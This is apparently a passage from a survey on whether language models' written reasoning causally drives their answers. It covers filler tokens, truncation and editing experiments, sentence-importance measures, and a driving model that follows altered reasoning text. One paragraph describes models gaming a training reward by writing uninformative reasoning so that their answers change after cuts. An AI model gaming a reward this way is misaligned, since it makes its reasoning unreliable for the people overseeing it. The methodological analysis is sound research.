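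Some recent large models benefit from filler without this special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a task called two-fact addition from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 numbers raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which is consistent with the model using the extra tokens to work on the question, since it can't start before reading it. *Think Fast* (2026) found that counting, even to 1,000, had no overall effect across its benchmarks, but that repeating the question gave GPT-5.4 and the Opus models a moderate gain. Both methods add tokens, so those models seem to have benefited more from rereading the question than from the extra tokens.

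The choice of filler can matter more than its presence. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) compared six kinds, including spaces, full stops and padding tokens. The best gain was 12.4 points, but more than 64 padding tokens severely harmed every model except one. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler made of animal, fruit or colour names cut one model's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to nearly zero. Animal names also made the model break the required answer format, so part of the drop was not caused by losing the reasoning.

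*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole text with a single ellipsis, citing evidence that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements. This avoids long, unnatural input but removes most of the extra computation, so the test is close to using no text. To test whether extra computation is enough, a tester should try several long fillers and judge by the best result.

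### Cutting and editing longer reasoning

Current reasoning models often write hundreds of sentences where the 2023 model wrote four. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut these texts off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model on maths, logic and science questions. The model's confidence in its answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Depending on the questions, the largest jump came 43–68% of the way through the text for gpt-oss-20b and 13–23% of the way through for Gemma.

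They then tested the text on both sides of the jump by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from the AIME 2025 maths contest. In one version, they kept only the text up to the jump and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole text and changed numbers only after the jump.

| Numbers changed | Same answer, first part corrupted | Same answer, later part corrupted |
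|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Removing the later part left every answer unchanged, so the model didn't need it. Yet corrupting half of the numbers in it changed 28% of the answers. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer. That is right when the steps are removed, but too strong when they contain errors. The comparison between the two columns is also uneven, because the corrupted later part followed an intact solution, while nothing followed the corrupted first part.

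Scalena and colleagues dropped every text where the model had already answered correctly without reasoning or where the text had added little confidence, so their study can't show how often these models need to reason. In the remaining cases, they used a probe of the model's internal states to detect when the answer had settled. Stopping there cut up to 55% of the text with little loss of accuracy.

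If a model can continue reasoning after its written reasoning is edited, it usually still reaches the correct answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. They made seven kinds of edit, such as adding random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph, a false fact, a wrong step or the opening of unrelated reasoning, at five points in the text. Each model then wrote eight continuations. In most conditions, the majority of continuations were correct for nearly all problems, although early edits did more harm and smaller models recovered less well.

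The models recovered by writing more reasoning text, so their recovery doesn't mean the text is unnecessary. Noise and misleading edits sometimes lengthened the text by over 200%. The models could do without a single damaged step because they could write another.

Paraphrasing, the mildest edit tested in 2023, lowered accuracy in these models. The reworded texts had fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", and the models wrote shorter continuations. Such phrases prompt the models to check further, so rewording them changes what the models do next. A tester who wants to change only the wording should keep these phrases.

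### Which sentences matter

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies the tests to single sentences in the written reasoning of 16 recent models. It describes removing one sentence at a time to see whether the answer changes, which it calls necessity, then showing each sentence alone to see whether the answer comes back, which it calls sufficiency. The tasks included judging film reviews and solving school maths problems. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus had necessity rates below 18%, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative".

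That conclusion goes too far if two sentences contain the same result, since the model can do without either one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) gives this redundancy as the reason a model can still answer correctly after someone removes or alters an important step. The tester has to remove both sentences together, as with backup components inside a network. The sufficiency test also needs a control, because a model that can classify a film review without any reasoning will also succeed when given any single sentence of reasoning.

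Forcing an early answer after each sentence can also give the wrong ranking. Suppose a model always does a certain calculation late in its solution. If it has to answer before that point, it fails, however good its plan was, and the calculation seems to deserve all the credit. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore let the model finish. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ in its place. They discarded replacements with a similar meaning and compared the two distributions of final answers:

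$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\big\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer with the sentence kept, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer with it replaced. The measure is near zero if the model gives the same answers either way.

Calculations had the largest effect when Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer early, but sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt mattered more when they let it finish. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It began by counting four for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. A sentence that leads the model to check the leading digit can determine its answer, while almost any attempt would include multiplying five by four.

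The evidence comes from 20 solutions to 10 maths problems, mostly by one model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers chose problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, where one sentence can change the outcome the most.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply Pearl's probabilities to reasoning steps. A chain is sufficient to the extent that inserting it would turn a wrong answer into the right answer y. A step $s_t$ in a successful chain S for question q is necessary with probability

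$$PN = P\big(A_{do(s_{<t},\, \bar s_t,\, s'_{>t})} \neq y \mid A = y,\, S,\, q\big)$$

where $\bar s_t$ is an incorrect or corrupted version of the step and $s'_{>t}$ are the new steps that follow from it. This definition makes a step look necessary whenever an error in its place would mislead the model, even if the model could have skipped it.

Their procedure for shortening a solution comes closer to a test of omission:

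1. Check that the whole chain leads to the right answer.
2. Take out a step and what follows from it, and have a model write several different continuations.
3. Have another model score each continuation for coherence and logic as well as the answer.
4. Keep the step only if the average score is low enough without it.

With one version of this procedure, solutions to school maths problems shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.0 on average, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. On the AIME contest, they shrank only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The procedure uses the correct answer to check each chain, so the higher accuracy doesn't show how well a model would do on new problems. The difference in shortening suggests that solutions to easy problems contain far more steps that can be cut.

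Tests of this kind also become less informative once developers train models to do well on them. *CRoS* (2026) examined models rewarded when their answers changed after a cut. Only 27% and 30% of the texts produced under two such rewards explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% under the paper's proposed method. A model can earn the reward by writing so little of use that it has to partly guess the answer, which makes the answer likely to change after any cut.

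### A driving model that follows wrong directions

In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the written reasoning of a model that chooses a car's direction from camera images, for example to reach the exit of an underground car park. The standard version writes a description of the scene and an analysis before it decides. At test time, the researchers left the images and the model unchanged but replaced that text with either a fixed text about an exit on the right, which ended with the decision to turn right, or the model's own text with the direction words reversed. They also trained versions that decide without writing anything first.

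| How the model was trained | Text before the decision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning first | Its own | 72.1 |
| Reasoning first | Fixed text, "turn right" | 11.8 |
| Reasoning first | Its own, directions reversed | 16.8 |
| No reasoning | None | 73.5 |
| Decision first, then explanation | None | 74.5 |
| Both orders | Its own | 71.7 |
| Both orders | None | 74.0 |

The sharp drop to 11.8 and 16.8 is strong evidence that the model follows the text even when the images contradict it. But both replacements supply a wrong direction, so they can't show how well the model would decide with no direction. If a model always followed its text, then the more often its original text was right, the lower it would score after the reversal. It would score just as low even if the images alone were enough for a perfect decision.

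Lin and colleagues argue that the reversed text rules out simple copying, and that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning, but their example doesn't distinguish between the two. The altered text still mentions a sign for a left turn but ends with the decision to turn right. A model that copied the last direction word would produce the same result. Deleting the final sentence and keeping the analysis would be a better test.

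Written reasoning isn't necessary to reach the standard model's performance on this task, since the model trained without it scored 1.4 points higher. But that comparison involves retraining, so it doesn't settle whether the standard model, as trained, needs its written reasoning. The model trained in both orders gives better evidence because the same weights can be tested both ways. It scored 2.3 points higher when it decided before reasoning, but it had been trained to do so.

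In the missing run, the model trained only to reason first would get the original images and decide before writing anything. It wouldn't need the text if it stayed within a point of 72.1, but a fall to 40 would mean that this model needs the text even though the task doesn't. A second run with irrelevant text of the same length would help distinguish a loss of useful content from confusion over the new format. Lin and colleagues announce both kinds of run but report neither score for the driving model.

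They do report a related measure, for which they replaced the reasoning with padding of equal length. The log-probability of the correct decision fell by an average of 1.81 in the model trained to reason first, which divides the probability by about six, but by only 0.31 in the model trained in both orders. The model trained to reason first may therefore depend heavily on its written reasoning, though the padding was also unfamiliar input, and a lower probability doesn't always change the decision.

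The researchers tested two general-purpose video models by changing only whether the prompt asked for the decision or the reasoning first. Deciding first raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 1.1 to 4.1 points, so those models didn't need to write their reasoning first on these benchmarks. A weaker version of the driving model did benefit from reasoning first, with an F1 of 68.9 when trained that way and 63.7 when trained without reasoning.

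Reasoning text can also be useful in training even when the model doesn't need it to make a decision. On a set of 90 simulated tasks for a robot arm, a model trained to act first and explain afterwards succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% for one that reasoned first. The baseline without reasoning succeeded 62.0% of the time, a figure cited from earlier work.
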